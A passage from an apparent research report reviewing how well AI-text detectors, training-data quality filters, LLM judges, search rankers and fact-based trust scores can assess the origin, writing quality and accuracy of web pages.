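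Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* tells students that a paper can be their own and still get flagged if they used a lot of AI to "clean it up". On this view, such a flag is not necessarily a mistake, because the detector has correctly detected AI involvement. But an institution that allows polishing needs to know whether the AI did more than polish.

### One set of texts, several definitions

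Both of these studies simulated collaboration by giving a model one request and keeping its output, but real collaboration is messier. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write short texts in an editor that recorded every change. In most sessions, the writers could ask a model to continue their text or revise a passage, and accept or reject the result. The researchers kept 362 texts, 95 of them written without AI. On average, the models supplied 51% of a text's tokens, and the text switched between human and AI passages 23 times.

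The recordings show where each token came from, so Dycke and colleagues could label the same texts under different definitions of "AI text" and score the detectors against each set of labels. One definition applies to whole documents and the others to single sentences. A language model did the labeling for the two policy-based definitions, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators.

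| What counts as AI text | F1, GPTZero / Pangram | False positive rate, GPTZero / Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half of its tokens from AI | 0.91 / 0.93 | 11.5% / 15.5% |
| A sentence with at least half of its tokens from AI | 0.87 / 0.85 | 18.1% / 33.5% |
| An AI sentence that gives a key idea or directly answers the prompt | 0.45 / 0.44 | 50.0% / 56.1% |
| An AI sentence that came from a request for more than polishing | 0.26 / 0.25 | 54.3% / 60.1% |

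The detectors went from very good to nearly useless on the same texts when the definition of what they should flag became narrower. Part of the fall in F1 occurred because having fewer targets lowers precision. The false positive rate does not depend on the number of targets, but it rose above 50% because the detectors kept flagging AI-polished sentences, which now counted as acceptable.

The false positives in the first row may include some correct labels. A document with 45% of its tokens from AI counts as human in that row, but the researchers treated a detector's "mixed" label as AI. If a detector correctly called such a document mixed, its answer would be counted as a false positive.

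### Wikipedia edits, short passages and other languages

People on the web often use AI for small jobs within a larger human-written text. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around four jobs for which Wikipedia editors use language models: writing the first paragraph of a section from retrieved sources, continuing a paragraph, summarising an article, and making a biased passage neutral. It contains 152,910 AI texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese.

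They first tested four freely available detectors on English text, half written by humans and half by GPT-4o. The detectors were 92–98% accurate when the prompt simply asked for a Wikipedia article about a subject, but 47–73% accurate on the four editing tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of one detector, Binoculars, fell from 97% to 47% on paragraphs that GPT-4o had continued.

Quaremba and colleagues connect this to the bound on AUROC. A model summarising a given article or neutralising a given sentence has little freedom, so its output stays close to what a person would write. Much of the wording in the neutralised passages is still the human editor's, even though the test labels each whole passage as AI.

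Poor training explained much of the failure. Quaremba and colleagues trained one classifier on articles written from simple prompts. It was 100% accurate on other such articles but 50.2% accurate on the editing jobs. It relied heavily on formatting marks, such as the equals signs that enclose a Wikipedia heading, so it could succeed on the simple articles without learning much about AI writing. When they trained the same kind of classifier on summaries and opening paragraphs instead, it was 90.7% accurate on the editing jobs and 92.8% accurate on the simple articles. They did not test Pangram or GPTZero, so it is unclear how well the strongest commercial detectors would do on these edits.

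Trained classifiers were much less accurate on shorter text. On English passages made neutral, they averaged 64.0% accuracy on single sentences and 79.7% on paragraphs. This agrees with Chakraborty and colleagues' theory, and it limits how useful detectors are for product descriptions, forum answers and short reviews. Even good detectors produce more false positives on short reviews.

Classifiers trained separately in each language were about equally accurate, averaging 90.9% on English summaries, 91.8% on Portuguese ones and 89.8% on Vietnamese ones. Results for untrained methods were mixed. GECScore, the best of them on English opening paragraphs, fell from 75.6% in English to 62.7% in Vietnamese, but Binoculars did slightly better in Vietnamese than in English. A detector trained mainly on English may still fail in other languages. Quaremba and colleagues did not measure this, because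 they ran the ready-made detectors only on English.

### Whether detectors treat groups of writers unequally

The best-known complaint about detectors is that they wrongly flag text by people who write in English as a second language. Researchers at Stanford found this problem in several detectors in 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported it as a strong bias that led to such writers being flagged and punished. The likely reason is that these detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI. Writers with smaller vocabularies use more of the common words that a language model rates as probable, so their text has lower perplexity. Pangram, which has a commercial interest in setting itself apart from older tools, accepts that several of them had this bias.

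Later, indirect evidence suggests that the best trained detectors have improved. Pangram flagged none of the human-written reviews in the peer-review study and none of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15. Many of these writers presumably learned English as a second language, though neither study recorded this.

People who write in a second language also have more reason to use AI for translation and correction, which exposes them to a different kind of false accusation. The peer-review study found that reviews translated by a language model were flagged about as often as polished ones, while Grammarly-style grammar corrections did not cause the problem. In 2023, according to Fortune, the writer Janelle Shane concluded that a student who had AI reword an essay was less likely to be flagged than one who never used AI. That has since partly reversed. In Karr and colleagues' test, rewriting older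 abstracts with AI raised the share that Pangram flagged from zero to 64%.

Detectors flag some academic fields much more often than others, but this may reflect AI use rather than bias. Among unmodified abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology, and GPTZero flagged 1.1% and 15.2%. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across fields, but caution that some of the recent authors may have used AI. Neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so the true flag rate for those years is unlikely to be above about 4%. Something has changed in theology abstracts since then, and AI use is an obvious candidate.

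For other groups, individual cases have been reported, but false accusation rates have not. Davalos and Yin report in Bloomberg that a professor accused a student of using AI because of a detector's result. She disputed the accusation and stressed that she is autistic. One case cannot show that autistic writers are falsely accused more often than others. Finding out would require testing detectors on a large sample of their writing.

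### Memorised text and unfamiliar models

Binoculars misclassified the US Constitution as AI-generated because language models have memorised it. Text that a model reproduces from its training data is just as hard to classify. Dycke and colleagues note that in such cases a machine generated the words but a person composed them. Some researchers would call such a passage human because it matches a collection of human writing, however it was produced. For a search engine, it makes no difference whether someone typed out a famous speech or got it from a chatbot.

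Detectors can memorise texts they were trained on. The reviews from 2017 and earlier have long been public, so Pangram and GPTZero may have trained on some of them. If so, the 0% and 1% false positive rates are too low. According to the peer-review study, this is unlikely to matter much for Pangram, but the evidence is the company's own separate figure of about one false positive in 10,000 human texts.

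Some detectors miss more AI text than others when the models and prompts change. The open-source detector Fast-DetectGPT caught 100% of reviews that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote from basic prompts, but only 72.1% of reviews that newer or different models wrote from more varied prompts. The detection rate fell from 97.8% to 46.0% for a simple detector based on average log-probability, and from 100% to 97.0% for Pangram. Because the models and prompts changed together, the test does not show how much each contributed to these drops.

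Pangram's strength may depend on a particular style of writing. Developers first train a language model to predict web text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on selected examples and ratings so that it behaves as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* compared base and post-trained models by having both continue the same openings from human-written news articles, essays and stories. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one, and used another model to filter out base-model text that had broken down into repetition or nonsense.

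Pangram flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models as AI-generated, but only 9.2% of those by base models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Models wrote all of these continuations, so a perfect detector of AI text would have flagged every one. Base-model text also shared longer runs of words with a large collection of pre-2023 web text than post-trained text did, which suggests that post-training makes a model's writing less like ordinary human text.

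The low detection rates for base models show that a detector can learn to recognise a chatbot's style instead of machine authorship in general. Base-model text may still be detectable in principle, since Pangram and GPTZero may have been trained on little of it. A developer that trains its model towards a style less typical of chatbots could lower detection rates without meaning to. This may be part of the reason Pangram missed most of the scientific abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer but few of those rewritten by GPT-5.

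### Deliberate rewording

Commercial services reword AI text to pass as human, and detectors' error rates on the reworded text vary widely. In the peer-review study, rewording reduced the share of fully AI-written reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" from 100% to 44.6%, though it labelled another 48.2% "Mixed". GPTZero's share fell from 96.7% to 86.7%, and the three open-source detectors missed all the reworded reviews. In Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the reworded abstracts. In Jabarian and Imas's test, which used a different rewording service, Pangram missed very few texts.

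It is hard to say why the results differ so much. The abstracts were shorter than the reviews, and the two 2026 studies used the same service, possibly in different versions or with different settings. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the reworded abstracts kept their meaning, so some that escaped detection may have been useless.

Rewording can also backfire on honest writers. In the peer-review study, putting AI-polished human reviews through the service raised the share that GPTZero labelled "AI" from 3.0% to 65.6%. For Pangram, the share rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%. A reviewer who tries to avoid a false accusation this way could make one much more likely.

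### Why benchmark results look so much better

Pangram's near-perfect result in Jabarian and Imas's test is compatible with everything above, because each passage was either fully human or fully AI-written. Much of the writing that people now want to check is a mix of the two, such as an AI-polished review or an article with a few generated paragraphs. The test's two error rates don't measure how a detector performs on mixed text.

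The same detector output can be a success or a failure, depending on the label it is judged against. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram's scores separated abstracts from 2013–15 from their AI rewrites with an AUROC of 0.98. That is close to perfect for detecting whether AI was used on a text, but a university that allows students to improve their prose with AI would flag 64% of permitted work at a threshold of 0.5.

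Raising a detector's threshold cannot separate a student's ideas from a model's, because it only requires stronger signs of AI in the wording. On the abstracts from 2023–25, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of rewrites it flagged only from 85.1% to 79.8%, and the share of originals it flagged from 15.8% to 14.9%.

A weaker detector's results can depend almost entirely on its threshold. In Dycke and colleagues' test, Binoculars flagged every document that counted as human, and its F1 score of 0.743 is exactly what a program would get by answering "AI" every time. In the peer-review study, the researchers set its threshold so that it flagged none of a sample of human reviews, and it then caught only 21.6% of the AI reviews written from basic prompts. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Dycke and colleagues ran Binoculars with a different underlying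 model, but either one alone would give a very incomplete picture of the detector.

### What a flag does to a writer

Editors now use detectors to screen submissions. Johnston's NPR report *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes writers who say these tools falsely flagged their work and who wonder why. Some fear that a flag could ruin their reputation or make them lose work before they have a chance to prove it wrong. Proving it wrong is difficult because the score comes without a reason that the writer could answer.

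People who act on a detector's score may also misread it. NPR (2025) interviewed a 17-year-old in Maryland whose teachers had accused her of using AI on three assignments. One accusation came with a screenshot from a detector that gave a 30.76% probability of AI use. Taken at face value, that score means she probably did not use AI. deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, says many people take Pangram's "100% AI" to mean that the detector is 100% certain, when it is an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote.

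Results can change between one scan and the next. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, quotes the journalist James Taranto, who rechecked three Wall Street Journal op-eds that a paper using Pangram had identified as AI-generated. The researchers' database had labelled the first op-ed "mixed", but Pangram's public website rated it fully human. The second went from "AI" to 44% AI, and the third from "mixed" to fully AI. The writer of the first said he used ChatGPT to check his grammar but did not paste in its output. The writer of the second said he did not use AI at all. Taranto concluded that such inconsistency discredits any accusation based on Pangram. His conclusion goes too far, given how rarely Pangram flags old human texts, but the inconsistency is a good reason not to name a writer on the basis of one scan.

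Karr and colleagues recommend that universities treat a detector's flag as weak evidence and look at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation before deciding. A search engine that ranks millions of pages automatically has none of this evidence, and the owner of a wrongly demoted page may never learn that a detector was involved.

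## Whether a classifier can judge how well a page is written

A search engine could ignore who wrote a page and score the writing itself. In the study closest to this idea, Bahri and colleagues at Google ran AI-text detectors on 500 million English web pages in 2020 to find out whether the detectors' scores would also predict language quality.

### AI-text detectors as quality scores

Both detectors in the study were designed to detect text written by GPT-2. One was OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier. The other, GLTR, uses GPT-2 to rank each token on a page by likelihood among all the tokens that could appear there. It counts how many tokens rank in the top 10, the top 100, the top 1,000 and below, and a simple classifier turns the counts into a score. Neither detector was trained on examples labelled for quality.

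For each detector, the researchers drew 35 pages from each of three groups: the 0.5% of pages with the lowest AI scores, the middle 0.5% and the highest 0.5%. They predicted that these groups would score 2, 1 and 0 for language quality, on a scale from incomprehensible (0) to reasonably well written (2). Two people then rated all 105 pages on this scale. For comparison, the researchers also scored the pages with an ordinary spam classifier.

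| Detector | Correlation with human ratings | Spam classifier's correlation on the same pages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector | 0.74 (0.64–0.82) | 0.45 (0.31–0.58) |
| GLTR | 0.71 (0.57–0.84) | 0.50 (0.32–0.66) |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

The method worked because GPT-2's text and bad web pages were both incoherent. Among the 0.01% of pages with the highest AI scores, Bahri and colleagues found pages that seemed to have been machine-translated into another language and back, sites selling essays to students, and pages that strung search keywords together. Some pornographic sites had long hidden passages of nonsense. One low-quality example inserts phrases about weight-loss products into a story about a commander and two jars of sake. The detector correctly picked these pages out as low quality,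 although many of them probably did not come from a language model like GPT-2.

This approach is practical because it needs no quality labels. A developer can train a language model on human text, have it generate more text, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The approach is less useful for explaining changes on the web. The share of pages with high AI scores jumped at the beginning of 2019, and Bahri and colleagues suggest better text generators as a possible cause. However, both AI text and bad writing raise the score, so we cannot tell from it which of them increased.

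The correlation of 0.74 also overstates how well the detector would do on ordinary pages. Two-thirds of the sample came from the extremes, where differences in quality are easiest to see. If the scores and ratings followed bell curves, a correlation of about 0.42 across all pages would produce 0.74 in a sample chosen this way. The study also left out pages under 7,500 characters, although low-quality pages were most common at around 3,000.

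The comparison with the spam classifier was not quite fair either. It was trained on emails from the Enron collection, where it was 96.9% accurate, and spam emails differ a lot from spam web pages. The researchers also picked pages to cover a wide range of the detector's scores, but didn't do the same for the spam classifier's. The study therefore doesn't show that an AI-text detector would beat a spam classifier trained on web pages. It also doesn't show that either tool can recognise an accurate page, since the ratings didn't cover factual correctness.

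Modern AI text is fluent, so the shared incoherence that made the method work has mostly gone. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that text was slightly easier to detect when it came from models whose answers people rated more highly on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. This may be because polished AI writing has a more distinctive style. A detector trained on today's models would therefore probably learn little about incoherence. The old detector might still catch keyword spam, but it would need a different kind of training to recognise a fluent page with no substance.

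### Filters that choose training data

Developers of language models have a similar sorting problem. They get much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of junk. Many developers therefore score every page with a small classifier and train only on the highest-scoring pages.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a well-known example. Its developers had the language model Llama 3 score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it would not favor highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores and used it to score FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. This took 6,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips, which is little for a collection of that size.

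The developers kept pages that scored at least 3, which contain 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the total. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a version that also includes pages scoring 2 has 5.4 trillion tokens. Lowering the cutoff by one point therefore adds more than a quarter of the collection.

The small model had an F1 score of 82% on pages held back from training. But the developers treated Llama's scores as the right answers, so the F1 score measures how well the small model matches Llama's scores, not how well either model recognises educational writing. The filter did produce useful training data. A language model trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 37% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb.

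The DCLM filter in *DataComp-LM* (2024) learned from examples instead of scores. Its developers trained a simple classifier to tell a set of "good" texts from random web pages, then kept the 10% of pages that most resembled the good set. The good texts were popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and examples from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection. A language model trained on the kept pages scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When Wikipedia was the good set instead, the resulting model scored 35.7.

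In a smaller experiment, the developers of DCLM also tried keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how much other pages link to them. Training on those pages produced a worse language model than training without further filtering. Link popularity may still help a search engine, because people searching the web and developers training a model want different things from a page.

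*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that OpenHermes 2.5 is synthetic, so part of what DCLM's classifier learned to recognise as good writing is AI-written questions and answers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) warns that such a classifier may mark down news articles just because their format is different.

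### What the filters reward

A page's score in a filter like DCLM depends on how much more common such pages are in the good set than on the web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of an ideal classifier as

score = *p*_good / (*p*_good + *p*_web),

where *p*_good is the probability of the page in the good set and *p*_web its probability on the ordinary web. Suppose that recipes make up 2% of the good set and 1% of the web, while chemistry lessons make up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web. Recipes score 0.67 and chemistry lessons score 0.91, even though recipes are more typical of the good set. A high score therefore means that a page is unlike the rest of the web as well as similar to the good examples.

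This explains the surprising finding that stricter filtering usually improved a language model's test scores but sometimes made the model worse at predicting the good texts themselves. Nait Saada and colleagues, who ran the experiments, conclude that these filters help mostly by removing bad pages, and that what they measure is closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality. That is more encouraging for removing garbled spam than for ranking the good pages that remain.

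To test the influence of style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, then scored both versions with three filters. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and by slightly more with the other two. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to a passing score of 3.

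Some of that increase may be deserved, since rewriting can make a page clearer, and the model may not always have kept the information unchanged. Still, a spammer could rewrite a page of false claims in the same way. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked three people to rate each of 100 pages by Llama's criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama's. Rewriting had changed the scores of these pages unusually much, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

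Filters also favor some subjects and writers over others. FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. A language model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, while one trained on unfiltered FineWeb was better at predicting Reddit posts and a Twitter collection built to study African American English. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) similarly says that filters that learn from Wikipedia, books and news carry an "implied judgment of preferred values".

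These filters don't remove AI text, and some AI text scores very high on them. *It's All Training* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 100 documents from each of six English collections. SYNTH, which is entirely AI-generated, had the highest average, while ordinary FineWeb pages averaged 1.21. SYNTH was made for training, so AI pages on the web may not score as well. To get human text, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) dropped every FineWeb-Edu page collected in 2023 or later rather than relying on the filter to exclude AI text.

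Newer filters still learn mostly from language models. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) extends the method to many languages and compares scores from three models. Gemma scored pages higher than Mistral did, and Mistral scored them higher than Llama did, but all three ranked the pages in much the same order. The study therefore keeps a fixed percentage of the best pages instead of using a fixed score as the cutoff. The classifier in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) learned from a language model's decisions about which pages to keep. Its developers warn that a classifier can agree with human judgements without selecting better training data, so they tested for both.

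### Language models as judges

A search engine could also use a large language model instead of the small classifier to rate each page, although this would cost much more. Researchers call such a model an "LLM judge". It uses a set of criteria to score a text or pick the better of two.

LLM judges often agree with people reasonably well. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which they agreed over 80% of the time on answers in ordinary chats. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples of AI-written research plans, and the best LLM judge, GPT-5-Thinking, matched the experts' majority view 75.3% of the time. The kappa was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

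Experts can disagree with each other more than they disagree with an LLM judge. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%. The test used only ten pairs of reports, all written by AI, so it could not show whether the judge prefers AI writing to human writing.

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 researchers to compare human and AI reviews of the scientific literature on topics they knew, without telling them who or what had written each draft. The researchers ranked the human drafts first, and AI systems won only 23.0% of the decisive comparisons against human drafts.

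The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to an LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, with minimal instructions. It greatly undervalued the human drafts, ranking them eighth out of ten. Its ranking of the nine AI systems was almost the same as the experts', with only two pairs of neighbours swapped.

The table shows how often pairs of judges agreed. The second LLM judge was DeepSeek-V3.2.

| What they compared | Two experts | LLM judge and expert | Two LLM judges |
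|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83% | 59% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 56% | 55% | 75% |
| Structure | 64% | 60% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 56% | 62% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 61% | 75% |

The clearest evidence against the LLM judge comes from overall usefulness, because the experts agreed with each other so often on it. On research suggestions, the LLM judge agreed with the experts slightly more often than they agreed with each other. The columns are not perfectly comparable, since the LLM judge got half a point whenever an expert chose neither draft.

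If a search engine used this judge to define good writing, AI origin would predict high quality, reversing the correlation that Bahri and colleagues found in 2020. If it used the experts' votes instead, AI origin would still predict lower quality.

The bias is partly fixable. Zhao and colleagues showed the judge a few similar comparisons with the experts' verdicts, along with research suggestions from human drafts. The correlation between its ranking and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79. To use this method, a search engine would have to collect expert verdicts on texts about a huge range of subjects. The researchers also warn that the method could entrench whatever style the experts are used to.

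LLM judges may favor AI text because it is familiar. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research showing that they recognize and favor their own writing, and later work linking this preference to how familiar a text is, not just to which model wrote it. They can also give too much weight to polish. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI answers to a Polish legal exam and scored the best and worst only five points apart. The human examiners scored two of those answers 29 points apart. GPT-4o and the examiners gave similar marks for style, but GPT-4o missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the examiners found.

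Using several LLM judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can share the same preferences. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences people highlighted in 120 web documents with those that models ranked as most important. In a typical document, where each reader or model chose 14 of 70 sentences, two readers had about four choices in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had almost nine. None of the 18 models agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Choosing important sentences is a different task from judging quality, but the result is a good reason not to treat agreement between models as confirmation that they are right.

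### A similar bias in search rankers

Some programs that rank search results also favor AI text. A neural ranker turns a query and each passage into lists of numbers and gives high scores to passages whose numbers fit the query's. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 rankers on 14 collections that contained human passages and AI rewrites with the same meaning.

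Five of the rankers were trained mainly on examples of queries with relevant and irrelevant passages. All five ranked AI passages higher on average in every collection, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. On five of the collections, AI passages took about 55–58% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more. The other eight rankers, which were trained differently, gave mixed results. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that older methods that match the words in a query are also inconsistent.

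Huang and colleagues traced the bias to the training examples. Passages that people had marked as relevant were more predictable to a language model than other passages, and AI text is also more predictable. A ranker can therefore learn to treat a fluent style as a sign of relevance. When the researchers trained three of the other rankers on the same kind of examples, all three shifted towards AI passages.

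They also found two ways to reduce the bias. The first was to train the rankers with irrelevant examples taken from passages that were relevant to other queries, so that the relevant and irrelevant examples were about equally fluent. This cut the average bias by about three-quarters but made the search results less accurate than the usual training did. The second was to remove the part of each passage's numerical representation that typically separates AI text from human text. This cut the bias by between 33% and 90%, depending on the ranker. The study used publicly available rankers, so it doesn't show how much Google's own ranking favors AI text.

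### What human readers prefer

Human readers don't agree about AI writing either. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared literary passages by humans and AI. When the AI was given only instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. The other readers thought the AI passages were better written, but they agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers).

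In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts judged the human passage better written than the AI passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained the AI further on high-quality books, both experts and ordinary readers preferred the AI passages. The extra training may have removed the clichés, awkward phrases and overly ornate language that the experts had disliked.

Clichés are an obvious thing to look for when trying to measure slop. But a score for clichés could help at most with detecting low value, which is only one part of Kagi's definition of slop. It would also penalize people who write in clichés.

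Readers may also mark a text down because they suspect AI wrote it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025. The program banned AI-written essays, but in the last year studied, 56% of applicants submitted at least one that GPTZero classified as AI-written.

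The essays improved after ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar, style and clarity. An LLM judge scored them on seven qualities, and the researchers weighted the scores to match the ratings of five admissions officers. The combined score correlated with the officers' ratings at 0.70. Some of the improvement could reflect an LLM judge's preference for AI text, but fewer grammatical errors are a real improvement in language quality.

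Although the AI-written essays were better written, each one lowered an applicant's estimated chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points in 2023 and 2024, after the researchers adjusted for hundreds of other facts about the applicant. The estimated penalty rose to 2.6 points when they compared essays of similar quality. Differences they could not measure may explain part of the penalty.

The admissions officers did not use AI-text detectors, and their guesses about which essays were AI-written had an AUROC of only 0.70 when measured against GPTZero's labels. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the LLM judge's quality score. Once the researchers accounted for this suspicion, GPTZero's label made no clear difference to the ratings. Someone who writes like a chatbot could therefore be marked down as much as someone who used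 one.

The ban makes the lower ratings hard to interpret, because the officers may have disliked the writing or may have been punishing applicants for breaking the rules. If they were punishing applicants, a classifier trained on their ratings could learn to penalize web pages for the same thing, even though no such ban exists there.

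## Whether a classifier can judge if a page is accurate

Suppose one page says the Eiffel Tower was "completed in 1889" and another says it was "completed in 1899". The first is right. The two phrases differ by one digit, so they would get the same score for language quality, and nothing in their style shows which is true. A classifier that sees only the text must either rely on knowledge it stored during training or use a proxy for accuracy, such as a writing style more common among unreliable publishers.

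A language model should be able to check the Eiffel Tower's date from stored knowledge, because the date appears in many training documents. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) develops such checks, using the model's internal signals as it reads a claim. This avoids searching for evidence, which can take from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim. But no model has stored the results of a product test from last week, and models tend to accept plausible claims about less famous subjects. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 long AI-written answers to check without searching. It accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in one test set and 42% in another.

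### What a text reveals without outside evidence

Style is a poor proxy for accuracy. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a 2018 study in which stylistic features separated hyperpartisan news from mainstream news fairly well (an F1 score of 0.78) but did badly at identifying fake news (0.46). Style is also easy to change. When researchers had language models rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets, the F1 scores of leading fake-news detectors fell by up to 38%. Other detectors labelled true news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it, which means they were partly detecting AI text instead of judging accuracy.

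Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, ran a much larger test of classifiers that see only the text. They collected 4.2 million news articles from 488 publishers and labelled each article reliable or unreliable according to its publisher's rating on the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They removed duplicates and masked publishers' references to themselves so that the classifier could not just learn publishers' names. Then they trained it on some of the articles and tested it on others that differed from those in a specific way. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

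| Test articles | Score |
|---|---|
| Same mix as the training articles | 0.46 |
| About COVID-19, with no such articles in training | 0.46 |
| On topics absent from training | 0.38 |
| From publishers absent from training | 0.37 |
| From other years | 0.33 |
| From left-leaning publishers, with none in training | 0.30 |
| From right-leaning publishers, with none in training | 0.19 |

Even in the first row, the classifier missed many of the unreliable articles. It did well on articles about the pandemic, perhaps because established publishers wrote about it much as they wrote about everything else. It did worst on publishers whose politics were not represented in its training data, which suggests it had partly learned the style of unreliable publishers on one side of politics. A search engine that used it could demote pages for their political style.

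These scores are hard to interpret because an accurate article from an unreliable publisher is labelled unreliable, so some of the classifier's "errors" may be correct judgements about the article. For the same reason, a high score would not have shown that the classifier could recognise a false claim. Verhoeven and colleagues also used a small general-purpose model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to rate the articles, and it scored only 0.25. Current models contain far more factual knowledge, but checking the date of the Eiffel Tower's completion would still depend on that knowledge and not on the prose.

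### Scoring a website by its facts

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried to judge websites by checking what they state against what the rest of the web states. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, they define a source's accuracy as the probability that it gives the correct value for a fact, assuming it gives any value at all. A site therefore isn't penalized for stating only a few facts, as long as they are correct.

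Programs called extractors first turn sentences into triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Extractors often make mistakes, and in Dong and colleagues' data these were far more common than factual errors on the pages themselves. A method that didn't distinguish the two would treat the extractors' mistakes as errors on the websites.

In their example, five extractors read eight pages. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two do not mention it. The extractors produce 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya", so counting the readings gives a tie. But three of the extractors mostly agree, and the other two produced four of the five "Kenya" readings that don't match the page. By estimating how reliable each extractor is, the method can work out what the pages probably contain.

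It estimates the truth of the facts and the accuracy of the sources together. It starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time and works out which values are most probable. It then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it gives, uses the new accuracies to judge the facts again, and repeats.

Suppose every fact has ten possible wrong values, all equally likely. A source that is right 80% of the time gives any particular wrong value 2% of the time, so each page that gives "USA" multiplies the odds of "USA" over "Kenya" by 0.8/0.02, or 40, and each page that gives "Kenya" divides them by 40. With four pages for "USA" and two for "Kenya", the odds are 40 × 40, or 1,600 to 1, in favor of "USA", the correct value.

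This calculation assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. If three more sites copied one of the "Kenya" pages, there would be five "Kenya" pages against four, making the odds 40 to 1 in favor of the false answer. Later rounds could correct this if the copying sites also got other facts wrong. A spammer could prevent that by copying accurate pages and changing only one fact. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect copies across billions of pages.

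They applied the method to 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion pages. It found the five or more facts needed for a score on 119 million pages (about 6%) and 5.6 million websites (about 22%). The scores had almost no relationship with link popularity, as measured by PageRank. Of 15 popular celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. They also checked by hand 100 random sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search engine that ranks by links alone would therefore miss many accurate sites.

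Most of the 15 sites that failed the manual check contained too many trivial facts. For instance, a site about Hindi films can score well by repeatedly stating that each film is in Hindi. The method also needs facts that fit its triples, such as nationalities and dates of birth. A claim like "Boiling water does not remove lead" fits badly, as does much of the advice that people search for.

### Checking one claim at a time

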